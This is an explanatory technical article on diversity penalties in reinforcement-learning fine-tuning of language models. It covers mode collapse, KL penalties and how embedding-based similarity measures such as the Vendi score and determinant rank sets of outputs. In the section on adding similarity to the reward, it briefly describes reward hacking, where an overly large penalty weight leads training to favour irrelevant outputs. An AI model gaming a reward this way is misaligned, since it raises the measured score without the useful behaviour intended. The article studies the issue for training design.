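# Diversity penalties for sets of language model outputs: measuring similarity in feature space and the cost in quality

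## Why fine-tuned models repeat themselves and what a diversity penalty does

A diversity penalty lowers the reward a language model receives during training for an output that resembles the others it generated for the same prompt. Researchers add it because fine-tuning, the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, tends to make a model give close variants of one answer to requests that have many good answers.

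A language model assigns a probability to every text that could follow a prompt, and a program samples an answer from that distribution piece by piece, so two answers to the same prompt can differ. Fifty requests for a metaphor about time might yield forty answers that compare it to a river, a few that compare it to a weaver and one that compares it to a thief. The outputs that a model generates for one prompt in one training step form a *sampled set*, also known as a group or batch.

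To compare the outputs in a sampled set, a computer first has to represent them as numbers. A *feature map*, or encoder, is a fixed function, usually a neural network, that turns a text into a vector, called the text's *embedding*. The embedding of "Time is a river" should be closer to that of "the hours flow past like water" than to that of a recipe for soup. *Cosine similarity* measures closeness by the angle between two vectors. It is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. A set's *mean pairwise similarity* is the average cosine similarity over all pairs of different outputs.

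### Matching a distribution and maximising a reward

Pretraining, the first stage of training, fits the model to a huge body of text by lowering its *cross-entropy*, the average negative log probability the model assigns to the text. Cross-entropy is a *proper scoring rule*, which means that its expected value is lowest when the model's distribution equals the *reference distribution*, the one the text came from. Suppose 70% of writers compare time to a river and 30% to a thief. A model that assigns these answers probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 has a cross-entropy of 0.61. A model that assigns them 0.99 and 0.01 has a cross-entropy of 1.39, because its loss is very large whenever a writer chooses the thief. A model's *fidelity* is how closely its distribution matches the reference distribution.

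Reinforcement learning, usually a later stage, drops that target. It uses a *quality reward*, which is a score for a single output. The score comes from a reward model (a network that predicts which answers people prefer), a judge or an automatic check. In mathematics, for example, *DRA-GRPO* (2025) describes a reward of 1.0 for an answer that exactly matches the known solution. A *policy gradient* method samples outputs and makes each one more or less likely according to its reward. (The "policy" is the model's distribution over outputs.) If "12" is right and "13" is wrong, the update raises the probability of the text that led to "12".

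*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization, or *GRPO*, which scores each output against the others in its set. The survey *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025) explains that an output's advantage is its reward minus the group's average reward. Four answers with rewards 1, 1, 0 and 0 have an average of 0.5, so the two right answers get +0.5 and the two wrong ones get −0.5. The usual version also divides by the group's standard deviation. If all four answers are right, every advantage is zero and the reward has no effect on the update. GRPO suits a diversity penalty well because it already generates many outputs per prompt, which the penalty can compare.

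### Why the best policy is a narrow one

Reinforcement learning maximises expected reward, the sum over all outputs of probability times reward. This is a weighted average, so it reaches its maximum only when all the probability is on the highest-scoring output. If three metaphors score 0.90, 0.89 and 0.88, an even split gives an expected reward of 0.89. Moving probability to the first metaphor raises this steadily, up to 0.90 when the first has all of it. The optimum therefore always produces the first metaphor, even though a gap of 0.01 is probably within any judge's margin of error.

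*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) makes this argument and distinguishes the problem from two more familiar ones, poor exploration and a flawed reward. Better exploration would not help, because the optimum is the same even if training samples every possible text equally often. Even if the reward matched human preferences perfectly, the best policy would still produce only the top answer.

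With a pass-or-fail reward, many answers tie for the top score. Dymetman (2026) points out in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that every distribution over correct answers then has an expected reward of exactly 1, whether it covers one of them or all of them. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) therefore claims too much when it offers a proof that the optimum puts probability 1 on a single correct answer. Since the objective neither rewards nor penalizes variety among correct answers, the loss of variety must have another cause.

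Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, found a cause in the dynamics of training. For a simplified model that chooses directly among outcomes, they derived how the ratio of two probabilities changes:

d/dt log(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

Here a is the advantage, the outcome's reward minus the current average. Each outcome's push is multiplied by its own probability, so of two equally good answers, the more probable one gains probability faster. If two correct answers start at 0.4 and 0.2 and a wrong answer starts at 0.4, the equation takes the ratio between the correct answers from two to one to roughly eight to one by the time the wrong answer has fallen to 0.01. The drift slows as errors disappear because the advantages shrink towards zero, so when correct answers earn equal rewards, it is slower than the word "collapse"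 suggests.

### What a KL penalty preserves

The standard countermeasure is to charge the model for moving away from where it started. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures that distance as the average, over the model's own outputs, of the log ratio between the new and the old probability. Training then maximises expected reward minus β times the divergence, where β sets the strength of the charge. Korbak and colleagues show that the best policy is now

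π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

with π₀ the starting model. The optimum is the starting model reweighted by reward, and no output that had some probability loses all of it.

In a toy example from Dymetman, the starting model gives five answers probabilities of 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25, and only the first three are valid. The formula's policy gives a valid answer about 88% of the time with β = 0.5 and 99% of the time with β = 0.2. In both cases the three valid answers keep their original proportions of 10 to 22 to 18. As β approaches zero, the optimal policy approaches what Dymetman calls the filtered model, which is the starting model with the invalid answers removed.

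That protection is real but limited. It preserves the starting model's proportions, so a model that starts narrow stays narrow. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026) notes that such penalties do not distinguish which properties of the old distribution deserve keeping. The divergence also uses the probabilities of exact texts and does not measure how similar the texts are, so ten paraphrases of the river count as ten different outputs. A small β also magnifies slight differences in reward. At β = 0.02, a reward lead of 0.1 multiplies an answer's odds by about 150.

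Real networks can rarely represent the ideal distribution exactly, so they have to approximate it. Dymetman compares two approximations in the toy case. One almost reproduces the filtered model and gives valid answers 93% of the time. The other puts 88% of its probability on a single answer and gives valid answers 98% of the time. A calculation from his numbers shows that the second policy scores better on the objective once β falls below about 0.064. Lowering β to get more correct answers can therefore bring back the concentration that the penalty is meant to prevent.

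The experiments give mixed results that fit this explanation. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) reports that diversity keeps falling without a KL term and that, if the starting model is reasonably capable, the term preserves some diversity but lowers training accuracy. In the experiments of *The Choice of Divergence* (2025), the usual KL direction produced a single style of solution, while the opposite direction, which averages over the old model's outputs, produced several. According to the overview in *SAGE* (2026), many recent methods drop the KL penalty or weaken it during training.

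### How alike the outputs are

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) made the best-known measurement in *Artificial Hivemind*. They sampled 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests from real chatbot users, with settings that allow a good deal of randomness. In 79% of cases, the mean pairwise similarity among a model's answers to the same request exceeded 0.8. Answers from different models were also similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. By comparison, randomly paired answers to different requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

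In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue that this last comparison is much too easy, because two answers to the same request share a topic, a language and a format even when they don't repeat each other. Using answers from the original study, they measured the similarity of pairs that respond to the same prompt with different ideas, such as a river metaphor and a thief metaphor. The median was 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8. They also reproduced the basic measurement on newer models, with an average of 0.805. Some excess similarity remains, since pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 about two to three times as often as the different-idea pairs. But a similarity of 0.8 is much less alarming when answers with different ideas typically score about 0.7.

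Neither study had a human baseline. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) supplied one from a dataset in which about three volunteers had answered each prompt. The study sampled 50 answers from each of 23 models to 390 prompts in 13 languages. Similarity was 0.857 between answers from the same model, 0.750 between answers from different models and 0.657 between answers from different people. Comparing different models with different people is fairer than comparing one model with several people, and it still leaves a gap of 0.093. The gap between same-model and human similarity remained with a different encoder. It also remained when every answer was cut to 500 characters, which matters because the models wrote about four times as much as the people.

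The same pattern appears in stories, measured with a different method. Thennal D K and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, took 44 prompts from a Reddit writing forum, with human stories for each, and had ten models write to the same prompts. An automatic method then picked which of two candidate stories was closer in narrative to a reference story. When one candidate came from the same source as the reference, the method picked it 80% to 90% of the time for nearly all the larger models, but 30.8% of the time for human stories. A person's story therefore usually resembled a model's story more than it resembled another person's. Thennal D K and Hatzel interpret this as convergence on a generic average narrative. The automatic method agreed with human annotators 82% of the time on a sample of 100.

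By contrast, *What and Whose Knowledge?* (Wright, Masud and colleagues, 2025) found that diversity has risen over three years of releases in every model family tested except Qwen. The study broke 1.7 million responses from 27 models into 70 million factual claims on 155 topics and counted how many distinct claims each model effectively made. Diversity is still low. An ordinary web search gave at least 18.7% more than GPT-5, the most diverse model in the study, and larger models were less diverse than smaller ones. These results are compatible with the other findings because each topic's claims came from 200 differently worded prompts, and a model can make more distinct claims across all 200 while still repeating itself on any one of them.

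### Where the narrowing happens

In the open model family Olmo 3, most of the loss of diversity came before reinforcement learning, so reward maximisation can't be the whole explanation. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compares the copies of Olmo 3 that its developers released after each training stage. Across 15 tasks and 16 outputs per prompt, mean pairwise similarity rose from 0.68 in the pretrained model to 0.88 and 0.89 in two finished versions. The biggest drop in diversity came in the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers. The reasoning version lost 62% of its original diversity in this stage, and the general assistant lost 38%. Training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers then removed another 4% and 23% respectively. Reinforcement learning, run without a KL penalty, restored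 4% in the reasoning version and removed 5% in the general assistant. Models that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning kept 93% of their diversity.

Supervised fine-tuning uses cross-entropy, a proper scoring rule, so it trains the model to match the distribution of its examples. Two other language models wrote the examples for the reasoning version, which would explain its loss of diversity. Springer and colleagues found that in the Qwen and Llama families, diversity consistently grows with model size before fine-tuning and falls with size after it, plausibly because larger models fit the narrow examples more closely. The order of losses across training stages differs between models. For OLMo 2, the previous generation, *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) reports a fall in diversity at every stage, including reinforcement learning.

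Some of the variety that fine-tuning removes was there only because many of the pretrained model's outputs were wrong, so losing it does no harm. When Karouzos and colleagues compared only correct outputs, 83% of the drop in diversity remained on a test of following instructions, but only 38% remained on a set of short programming problems. On creative writing, the final fine-tuned models beat the pretrained one in more than 97% of comparisons, even though their stories were far more alike. Restoring the pretrained model's level of diversity is therefore a poor goal in itself.

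Remedies that don't require retraining have had modest results. Thennal D K and Hatzel showed models all the earlier stories and told them to write something as different as possible, but the new stories were still much more similar to each other than to human ones. Raising the sampling temperature, which flattens the distribution the model draws from, helped only a model that had not yet gone through preference training. Schaeffer and colleagues had more success rewording the metaphor prompt, which cut the share of the most common idea from 0.48 to about 0.35 but did not significantly increase the number of distinct ideas. They also note that the *Artificial Hivemind* study offered no evidence that changes in training would do better.

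### Adding similarity to the reward

A diversity penalty changes what training maximises. In its basic form, the reward for output i is

Rᵢ = Qᵢ − λ · Sᵢ

where Sᵢ is the output's average similarity to the rest of its sampled set and λ is a weight. Qᵢ is either a quality reward or an *alignment term*, which rises with the output's similarity to a reference answer in feature space and has nothing to do with AI alignment in general. Unlike a KL penalty, this term makes no reference to the starting model, so it can push towards variety that the starting model had already lost.

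Suppose a set holds three river metaphors, each of quality 0.9, and one thief metaphor of quality 0.8. The river metaphors have a similarity of 0.9 to one another and 0.7 to the thief metaphor, so S, the average similarity to the other answers, is 0.83 for each river metaphor and 0.70 for the thief metaphor. With λ = 0, the thief metaphor's reward is below the group average, so GRPO makes it rarer. All four rewards are equal at λ = 0.75, and above that weight GRPO makes the thief metaphor more common.

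If the thief is replaced with an irrelevant sentence of quality 0.2 and similarity 0.1 to the others, training promotes that sentence too when λ is above 1.31. This is *reward hacking*, because the measured reward rises without the useful variety it was meant to encourage. A smaller weight can also do harm if the task has a reference distribution. Where 70% of people would say "river", a penalty that drives the model to an even split makes its outputs more varied but less faithful to that distribution. Choosing λ therefore means weighing the useful variety a given value adds against the quality or fidelity lost.

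## Computing the similarity of a batch of outputs

Before applying the weight λ, a training program computes a number for how similar the outputs in a sampled set are. It selects the text to compare, runs that text through an encoder, pools the result into one vector per output, scales each vector to length 1, compares every pair, and combines the comparisons into that number. Each step can be done in more than one way, and different choices can change which of two batches is rated more similar.

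### Choosing the text and the encoder

Reasoning models write a long hidden train of thought before they answer. If the program embeds this reasoning too, two outputs with the same answer can look different because the model reached it by different routes. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026), which presents a method for training models to give varied answers, removes the hidden reasoning and embeds only the final text. In mathematics, embedding the reasoning can make sense, since the final answers should agree and any useful variety is in how the model reaches them.

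Long outputs cause another problem because most encoders ignore text past a length limit, so two stories with the same opening can count as near-duplicates however differently they end. The emb-diversity software package for measuring diversity (Su, Velayuthan and colleagues, 2026) can split a long text into chunks, embed each chunk and average the vectors. The average covers the whole text but loses the order of the chunks, so two stories with the same scenes in a different order get almost the same vector.

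The usual encoder is a sentence encoder, a fairly small network trained to place texts with similar meanings close together. *Forty Shades of Blue* uses MiniLM, which has 22 million parameters and turns each text into 384 numbers. *Creativity Benchmark* (Bhat, Browne and Bingemann, 2025), a test of marketing ideas, uses an encoder that produces 1,024.

The encoder determines which kind of difference between outputs is measured. Su and colleagues compared 826 essays by people with 826 by language models on the same topics. With an encoder for meaning, the average distance between essays was 0.825 for people and 0.824 for the models. With an encoder for writing style, it was 0.348 for people and 0.089 for the models. The models' essays were about as varied as the human ones in content but much more alike in style. A diversity penalty based on the meaning encoder would miss that similarity in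 style.

A program can also use the language model's own activations. Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026), in *Matching Features, Not Tokens*, make a frozen copy of the model before training and feed it the prompt and the answer together. They take the activations at a quarter, half and three quarters of the network's depth, scale each layer's vector to length 1 and join the three end to end. The cosine similarity of two joined vectors is then the average of the three layers' cosine similarities, so no layer outweighs the others just because its activations are larger. They use middle layers because early layers mostly hold low-level information about the text and the last ones specialise in predicting the next word.

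### Pooling and normalising

An encoder produces one vector for each token (a word or piece of a word), and pooling turns these into one vector for the whole text, usually by averaging them or keeping only the last one. In a network that processes text from left to right, the last token's vector can depend on everything before it. In such a network, the prompt's tokens also have the same activations in every output of the batch, so including them in the average makes the outputs look more alike. For example, if the prompt's and the answer's contributions to the average are vectors of equal length at right angles, two answers with a true similarity of 0 get a similarity of 0.5.

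When Jelassi and colleagues varied the design of their feature map, the two changes that hurt the trained model most were averaging and leaving out whitening, a rescaling that stops a few directions from dominating the comparison. The size of the network mattered much less. A frozen model with 7 billion parameters did about as well as the copy with 1.5 billion, and even random weights did only modest harm.

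The program normalises the vectors by dividing each one by its length. The dot product of two normalised vectors is their cosine similarity, so the program can compute the whole similarity matrix with one matrix multiplication.

### The average over all pairs

Suppose a model has produced four answers to one prompt. A, B and C are near-paraphrases, and D is off topic. The similarity matrix has 1 on its diagonal because every answer is identical to itself:

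| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| B | 0.95 | 1 | 0.92 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.90 | 0.92 | 1 | 0.15 |
| D | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 1 |

The similarities of the six pairs add up to 3.37, so the mean pairwise similarity is 0.562. Many papers instead report the cosine distance, which is 1 minus the similarity and averages 0.438 here. Bhat and colleagues averaged this distance over the 45 pairs among ten answers to each prompt, then averaged over prompts. To compare two models, they averaged over the 100 pairs that take one answer from each model.

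No pair in the example has a similarity anywhere near 0.562. Three pairs are at 0.90 or above and three are at 0.25 or below, and the average hides the split. A short derivation shows how much it hides. Let e₁ to eₙ be the unit vectors and m their mean, so that their sum is n·m. The squared length of that sum is n²|m|². It also equals the sum of all the entries of the similarity matrix, which are n ones on the diagonal and n(n − 1) similarities between different outputs. Subtracting the ones and dividing by the number of remaining entries gives

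mean pairwise similarity = (n|m|² − 1) / (n − 1)

In the example |m|² is 0.6713, and (4 × 0.6713 − 1) / 3 is again 0.562.

The average therefore depends on the vectors only through the length of their mean. If two outputs lie at one point and two at the opposite point, their mean is zero and the formula gives −1/3, the lowest value possible for four outputs. Four outputs spread evenly, like the corners of a regular tetrahedron around its centre, also have a mean of zero and score −1/3. A penalty on the average is thus the same for two opposite answers, each given twice, as for four different answers spread evenly.

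The problem occurs even when no embeddings point in opposite directions, which text embeddings rarely do. For example, two copies of one answer and two copies of an unrelated answer, with a similarity of 0 between them, have a mean pairwise similarity of 1/3. Four different answers have the same mean if every pair has a similarity of 1/3.

In a small experiment in *Post-Training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) trained a model to recommend a city to visit and then sampled it 100 times. With a quality reward alone, the model kept recommending the same city. When they added the average pairwise distance to the reward, two cities dominated. A reward based on the determinant of the similarity matrix produced the widest range of cities.

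### The nearest neighbour

An output's nearest-neighbour distance is 1 minus its highest similarity to any other output in the batch. A and B are each other's nearest neighbours, at a distance of 0.05. B is also the nearest neighbour of C, at 0.08, and of D, at 0.75. The batch's Chamfer distance is the average of these four distances, about 0.23.

This measure rewards an output for having no near-duplicate in the set. *Forty Shades of Blue* applies it to sets of six answers and halves each distance so that it lies between 0 and 1. It rewards each answer only for its own distance, so one outlier doesn't raise the rewards of five answers that repeat each other. In the example, D earns a large reward and the three paraphrases earn almost nothing, however far D is from them.

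The measure ignores everything beyond each output's closest neighbour, so it cannot distinguish three different ideas that each appear twice from six copies of one idea. In both cases, every nearest-neighbour distance is zero.

### The determinant

The determinant of the similarity matrix is the squared volume of the box whose edges are the embedding vectors. The determinant is 1 when all the vectors are at right angles to each other and 0 when any two coincide. For two outputs with similarity s it is 1 − s², which gives 0.0975 for A and B alone.

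Each further output multiplies the determinant by a factor between 0 and 1, the squared length of the part of its vector that the earlier outputs don't already cover. C multiplies it by 0.147 and D by 0.89, which gives

0.0975 × 0.147 × 0.89 ≈ 0.013

D is almost entirely new, so its factor is close to 1, and the determinant is tiny because of the paraphrases. The determinant is high when every output adds a direction of its own, but a single redundant output can bring it close to zero, however different the others are.

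Because the determinant shrinks so quickly, programs usually work with its logarithm, which is −4.4 for the example and minus infinity if the batch contains an exact duplicate. Chen and colleagues avoid infinite values by adding 1 to every diagonal entry of the matrix before taking the determinant. For four outputs, the logarithm then runs from 1.61 when all are identical to 2.77 when all are unrelated. The example scores 2.17, nearly halfway between them, even though its plain determinant is only about 1% of the maximum. The change makes the calculation stable but also makes the penalty for near-duplicates much smaller.

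The determinant can also fall when two outputs move further apart, so increasing volume and increasing distance are different goals. *Measuring Diversity* (Mironov and Prokhorenkova, 2024) proposes three requirements for a diversity measure. It should rise whenever any pair moves further apart and the other distances stay the same, it should not favour sets with duplicates, and it should change continuously. The average distance fails the second requirement. The determinant fails the first in the example, where lowering the similarity of A and D from 0.20 to 0.10 reduces it from 0.0127 to 0.0105. This happens because A and B are nearly the same vector, and the change makes the small difference between them point partly along D, a direction the batch already covers. The flaw is minor in practice.

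### The Vendi score

Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, borrowed the "effective number" of species from ecology. A forest with ten species can have an effective number of two if one or two species make up almost all the trees. Their score computes an effective number of outputs from a similarity matrix, without first sorting the outputs into categories.

The calculation divides the matrix K by n and finds the eigenvalues λ₁ to λₙ of the result. (These have nothing to do with the penalty weight λ.) They sum to 1 and can be read as the shares of the batch that lie along different perpendicular directions. The Vendi score is the exponential of their entropy:

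Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

In the example, the eigenvalues are 0.73, 0.24, 0.03 and 0.01. The largest corresponds roughly to what A, B and C have in common, the second to D, and the two smallest to the differences among the paraphrases. The entropy is 0.717 and the score is 2.05, on a scale from 1 for four identical outputs to 4 for four unrelated ones.

The score increases with both the number of directions and how evenly the outputs are divided among them. If A, B and C were exact copies and D were unrelated to them, the batch would score 1.75 rather than 2, because one of its two ideas appears three times as often as the other. Duplicates count as one item with more weight in this score, whereas a single duplicate reduces the determinant to zero.

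Friedman and Dieng also show that the average similarity becomes less sensitive as diversity grows. If a large set divides evenly among k unrelated ideas, its Vendi score is k and its average similarity is about 1/k. Going from 8 ideas to 16 doubles the score but lowers the average only from 0.125 to 0.063.

### What each number rewards

The differences are easiest to see in batches with the same average similarity. The table compares the example with two other batches of four outputs. In one, every pair of outputs has a similarity of 0.562. The other contains two pairs of exact duplicates, and outputs from different pairs have a similarity of 0.34.

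| Batch | Mean similarity | Average nearest-neighbour distance | Determinant | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C and D | 0.562 | 0.23 | 0.013 | 2.05 |
| Evenly spaced | 0.562 | 0.44 | 0.226 | 2.70 |
| Two pairs of duplicates | 0.562 | 0 | 0 | 1.88 |

The other three measures agree that the evenly spaced batch is the most diverse, while the mean treats all three alike.

In training, the most important property of a measure is how it responds to change. We can make the example less repetitive in two obvious ways. The first is to push D further off topic until its similarity to every other output is 0. The mean falls from 0.562 to 0.462, but the determinant only rises from 0.013 to 0.014 and the Vendi score from 2.05 to 2.09. The second is to replace C with an answer that stays on topic but has a new idea, with a similarity of 0.70 to A and B and still 0.15 to D. The mean then falls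 only to 0.492, while the determinant more than triples to 0.045 and the Vendi score rises to 2.43. A penalty on the mean therefore rewards the model more for moving an off-topic answer further away than for replacing a paraphrase with a new idea, while the determinant and the Vendi score do the opposite. The Chamfer distance is almost the same for the two changes, at 0.30 and 0.29.

All four measures count the off-topic D as diversity, and only a quality reward or an alignment term can count against it.

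### Reading the values on real text

Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, report both an average similarity and a Vendi score for the same kind of data. They asked each of 12 models for ten new hypotheses extending each of 50 materials science papers. The mean similarity was 0.72 between hypotheses from the same model and 0.64 between hypotheses from different companies' models. Ten hypotheses from one model had a Vendi score of 2.9, and taking them from ten different models raised it only to 3.6. For a set of biology papers, the same change raised the score from 2.6 to 3.1.

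If every pair among ten outputs were equally similar, the Vendi score would be about 3.1 at a similarity of 0.72 and about 3.8 at 0.64. This even spread gives the highest Vendi score possible for a given positive mean similarity, so the real hypotheses were probably spread fairly evenly rather than grouped in a few tight clusters. On data like these, the Vendi score adds little information beyond the mean similarity.

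The name "effective number" can also mislead, because a Vendi score of 3 for ten answers doesn't mean that the model had three ideas. The score is the number of completely unrelated items that would be equally diverse, and answers to one prompt are never completely unrelated. Schaeffer and colleagues found that answers with different ideas typically have a similarity of about 0.70. Ten answers with ten different ideas, all at that similarity to each other, would have a Vendi score of 3.2.

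### Set size

The measures change differently when a set grows. Adding D to A, B and C lowers the mean similarity from 0.92 to 0.56 and raises the Vendi score from 1.26 to 2.05, both of which indicate greater diversity. The determinant falls from 0.0143 to 0.0127, even though D is the most distinctive of the four outputs. Adding an output can never increase the determinant, because each new output multiplies it by a factor of at most 1.

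For independently sampled outputs, the mean pairwise similarity has the same expected value at any set size, and a larger set only makes the estimate less variable. Nearest-neighbour distances tend to shrink in larger sets because each output has more potential neighbours. The Vendi score cannot exceed the set size n, so a score of 3 indicates mostly distinct outputs in a set of 4 but much more repetition in a set of 16. Set size is fixed within a single GRPO run, so these effects don't matter there, but a determinant or Vendi score from a run with 4 outputs per prompt is not comparable with one from a run with 16.

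A determinant does little to increase diversity when sets are very small. When Chen and colleagues trained a model with two outputs per prompt on an instruction-following task, the share of distinct four-word sequences in its answers was 0.62, no better than the 0.64 from training on a quality reward alone. The share rose to 0.69 with four outputs and 0.79 with eight, and the average quality score stayed close to or above that of the quality-only model.

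### Cost

Comparing the encoded outputs in a training batch takes little compute. Eight outputs make 28 pairs, and with 384 numbers per vector, comparing every pair takes about 11,000 multiplications. The determinant and the Vendi score need a number of steps that grows with n³, where n is the number of outputs, but for eight outputs n³ is only 512. Even a small encoder needs millions of operations per token, so it accounts for nearly all of the compute, whichever measure is used.

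Computing time matters when measuring a whole dataset. In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) timed 21 measures on 10,000 texts. The mean pairwise distance took about 10 seconds, the logarithm of the determinant about half that time, and the Vendi score only 3% of it. The Vendi score is fast because the 10,000 × 10,000 similarity matrix has the same nonzero eigenvalues as a 384 × 384 matrix that the program can build directly from the embeddings. The mean can also be computed without comparing any pairs, because the formula above requires only the sum of the vectors.

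### Choosing among 22 measures

The emb-diversity package offers 22 measures. Ten summarise the distances between outputs, three use a graph that connects the outputs, four use the similarity matrix, like the determinant and the Vendi score, two first reduce the embeddings to two or three dimensions, and three use simple statistics of the vectors. Many of the measures are closely related. For example, at a fixed set size, the sum of all pairwise distances always ranks batches in the same order as their mean. The package's three defaults are the mean pairwise distance, the Vendi score and a measure called graph entropy.

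The benchmark by Su and colleagues is the most systematic guide to choosing a measure. They built series of five datasets, each with 10,000 sentences from Wikipedia, and varied only one property within each series: the number of topics, how evenly the sentences were divided among them, or how unrelated the topics were. They checked whether each measure put the five datasets in the right order. Averaged over the three properties, the rank correlation with the true order was 0.88 for graph entropy, 0.82 for the Chamfer distance and 0.77 for the Vendi score. The mean pairwise distance did well on simulated vectors, but on real text its correlation was about half as high. Su and colleagues advise against it and recommend graph entropy as the best single measure, followed by the Vendi score.

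That advice doesn't directly apply to a training batch of 4 to 16 outputs. Graph entropy takes each output's distances to all the others, converts them to shares of their total and measures how even the shares are. Dividing by the total removes the overall scale, so four outputs that all have a similarity of 0.99 to one another get the maximum score of 4.39, the same as four unrelated ones. In the package's own examples, the grammars of Dutch, Danish, Swedish and German have a mean distance of 0.079 and a graph entropy of 4.0. The mean distance is almost five times as high for Dutch, Hungarian, Basque and Yoruba, at 0.375, but their graph entropy is only 4.3. A diversity penalty based on graph entropy would therefore not discourage a model from producing four evenly spaced paraphrases.

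The benchmark is also weak evidence of how the determinant performs in small batches. The determinant's correlation with how unrelated the topics were fell from 1.00 on simulated vectors to 0.24 on Wikipedia sentences. But unlike a batch of eight outputs, 10,000 vectors with 384 numbers each have a similarity matrix with at least 9,616 eigenvalues of zero, so the determinant is zero unless the program adds a small constant to the diagonal.

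Several other measures are unsuitable for small sets. The diameter is the distance between the two most different outputs, so in the example it depends on C and D alone and ignores the paraphrases. Cluster inertia did well in the benchmark, but it first sorted the sentences into 200 clusters, which is impossible with eight outputs.

For a training batch, the most sensible alternatives to the mean are the nearest-neighbour distance, the determinant and the Vendi score. The nearest-neighbour distance is suitable when each output needs its own score, and the determinant when any redundancy should be penalised heavily. The Vendi score is the easiest to interpret and tolerates duplicates. The mean is still useful for comparing results with earlier studies, most of which report it.

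The ranking of measures also depends on the encoder. In the benchmark, mean pairwise distance computed with MiniLM was weak at detecting both the number of topics and their balance. With a much larger encoder from the Qwen3 family, it was reasonable at both. With E5, another large encoder, it was strong on balance but weak on the number of topics.

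## What embedding similarity misses

Every measure in the previous section starts from the similarities between pairs of outputs, so none of them can correct for an encoder that ranks the pairs wrongly. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (Deng, Brucks and Toubia, 2026) gives two examples from an experiment in which people and models proposed fitness products. One person suggested eating more fruit and vegetables daily, and another suggested eating plenty of fruit every day, but the similarity of the two was only 0.37. A model proposed a smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope, which had a similarity of 0.71, largely because both descriptions mentioned sensors, tracking and a companion app. A diversity penalty would treat the two fruit suggestions as the more varied pair.

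### Agreement with human ratings

In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested how well cosine similarity matches human judgment in general. They took 90 pairs of answers to the same prompt from the *Artificial Hivemind* data and edited some of the answers to change the form but keep the content. Three annotators rated each pair's overall similarity from 1 to 5. In a second round, annotators rated meaning and form separately. Cosine similarity from a large encoder, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, had a rank correlation of 0.42 with the ratings of meaning and a statistically insignificant 0.14 with the ratings of form.

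People judged form mainly by layout. The best predictor of their ratings was whether both answers used lists, with a correlation of 0.59, but across 500 pairs this feature's correlation with cosine similarity was only 0.14. A penalty computed with this encoder would therefore do little to vary layout. A developer who wants varied layout may do better with an encoder for style, like the one Su and colleagues used on essays.

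The moderate correlation with meaning is more worrying, because these encoders are meant to capture meaning. Qiu and colleagues got a correlation of 0.61 with the same encoder by comparing the answers sentence by sentence. Even BLEU, which counts the word sequences two texts share, reached 0.54. With only 90 pairs, the exact gaps are uncertain, but there are reasons to expect such gaps from how encoders work.

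General-purpose encoders learn mainly from search and text matching, where a passage on the right topic is usually a good match. Answers to one prompt all share a topic, so they differ mostly in ways that this training made less important. Pooling makes the problem worse. Suppose any two different sentences on a topic have a similarity of t, and an answer's embedding is the average of its sentences' unit vectors. Two answers of n sentences each, with no sentence in common, then have a similarity of

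nt / (1 + (n − 1)t)

With t = 0.5, this is 0.5 for one-sentence answers and 0.91 for ten-sentence answers. Averaging cancels much of what is specific to each sentence and keeps the topic they all share.

Embedding similarity can also count differences in form as differences in content. In a 2021 study reviewed by Schaeffer and colleagues, Tevet and Berant compared automatic measures with human raters. Cosine similarity from a sentence encoder was the best automatic measure of diversity in content, but it did worse on texts whose form gave no clue to how diverse their content was.

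Comparing whole answers and comparing sentences can lead to opposite conclusions. Qiu and colleagues compared models from five open families released between 2024 and 2026. The average cosine distance between different models' answers fell by 10%, which suggests that the models are converging, but the sentence-level distance rose by 9.6%. Results are much more consistent for answers from a single model, which are what a diversity penalty compares. Of 25 measures of content, wording, grammar, layout and style, 22 changed significantly, and 17 of those showed less variety, so the repetition that a penalty targets is not just an artefact of embeddings.

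### Longer texts look more alike

The formula above implies that similarity rises with length even when the content is just as varied. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, tested this on 20,000 Reddit comments of at least 150 words, cutting each to its first 10, 20, 40, 80 or 150 words. With DeBERTa-v3, a language model not trained to compare texts, the mean pairwise similarity rose from 0.904 at 10 words to 0.968 at 150. With BGE, a sentence encoder, it rose from 0.452 to 0.612. With mpnet, another sentence encoder, it stayed between 0.125 and 0.151 with no steady trend.

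This effect had already produced a false finding. An earlier study by Liu used DeBERTa to track two political forums and reported that conservative users' comments became unusually alike after December 2022, just after ChatGPT's release, while liberal users' comments changed far less. But the conservative users' comments had shrunk from an average of 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022 before levelling off. The shrinking had made the comments appear increasingly diverse, so when it stopped, they seemed to converge suddenly. Liu and Shu checked this by replacing every comment with a random one of about the same length from any group and month. These placebo data preserved only the lengths but reproduced 81% of the difference between the two groups.

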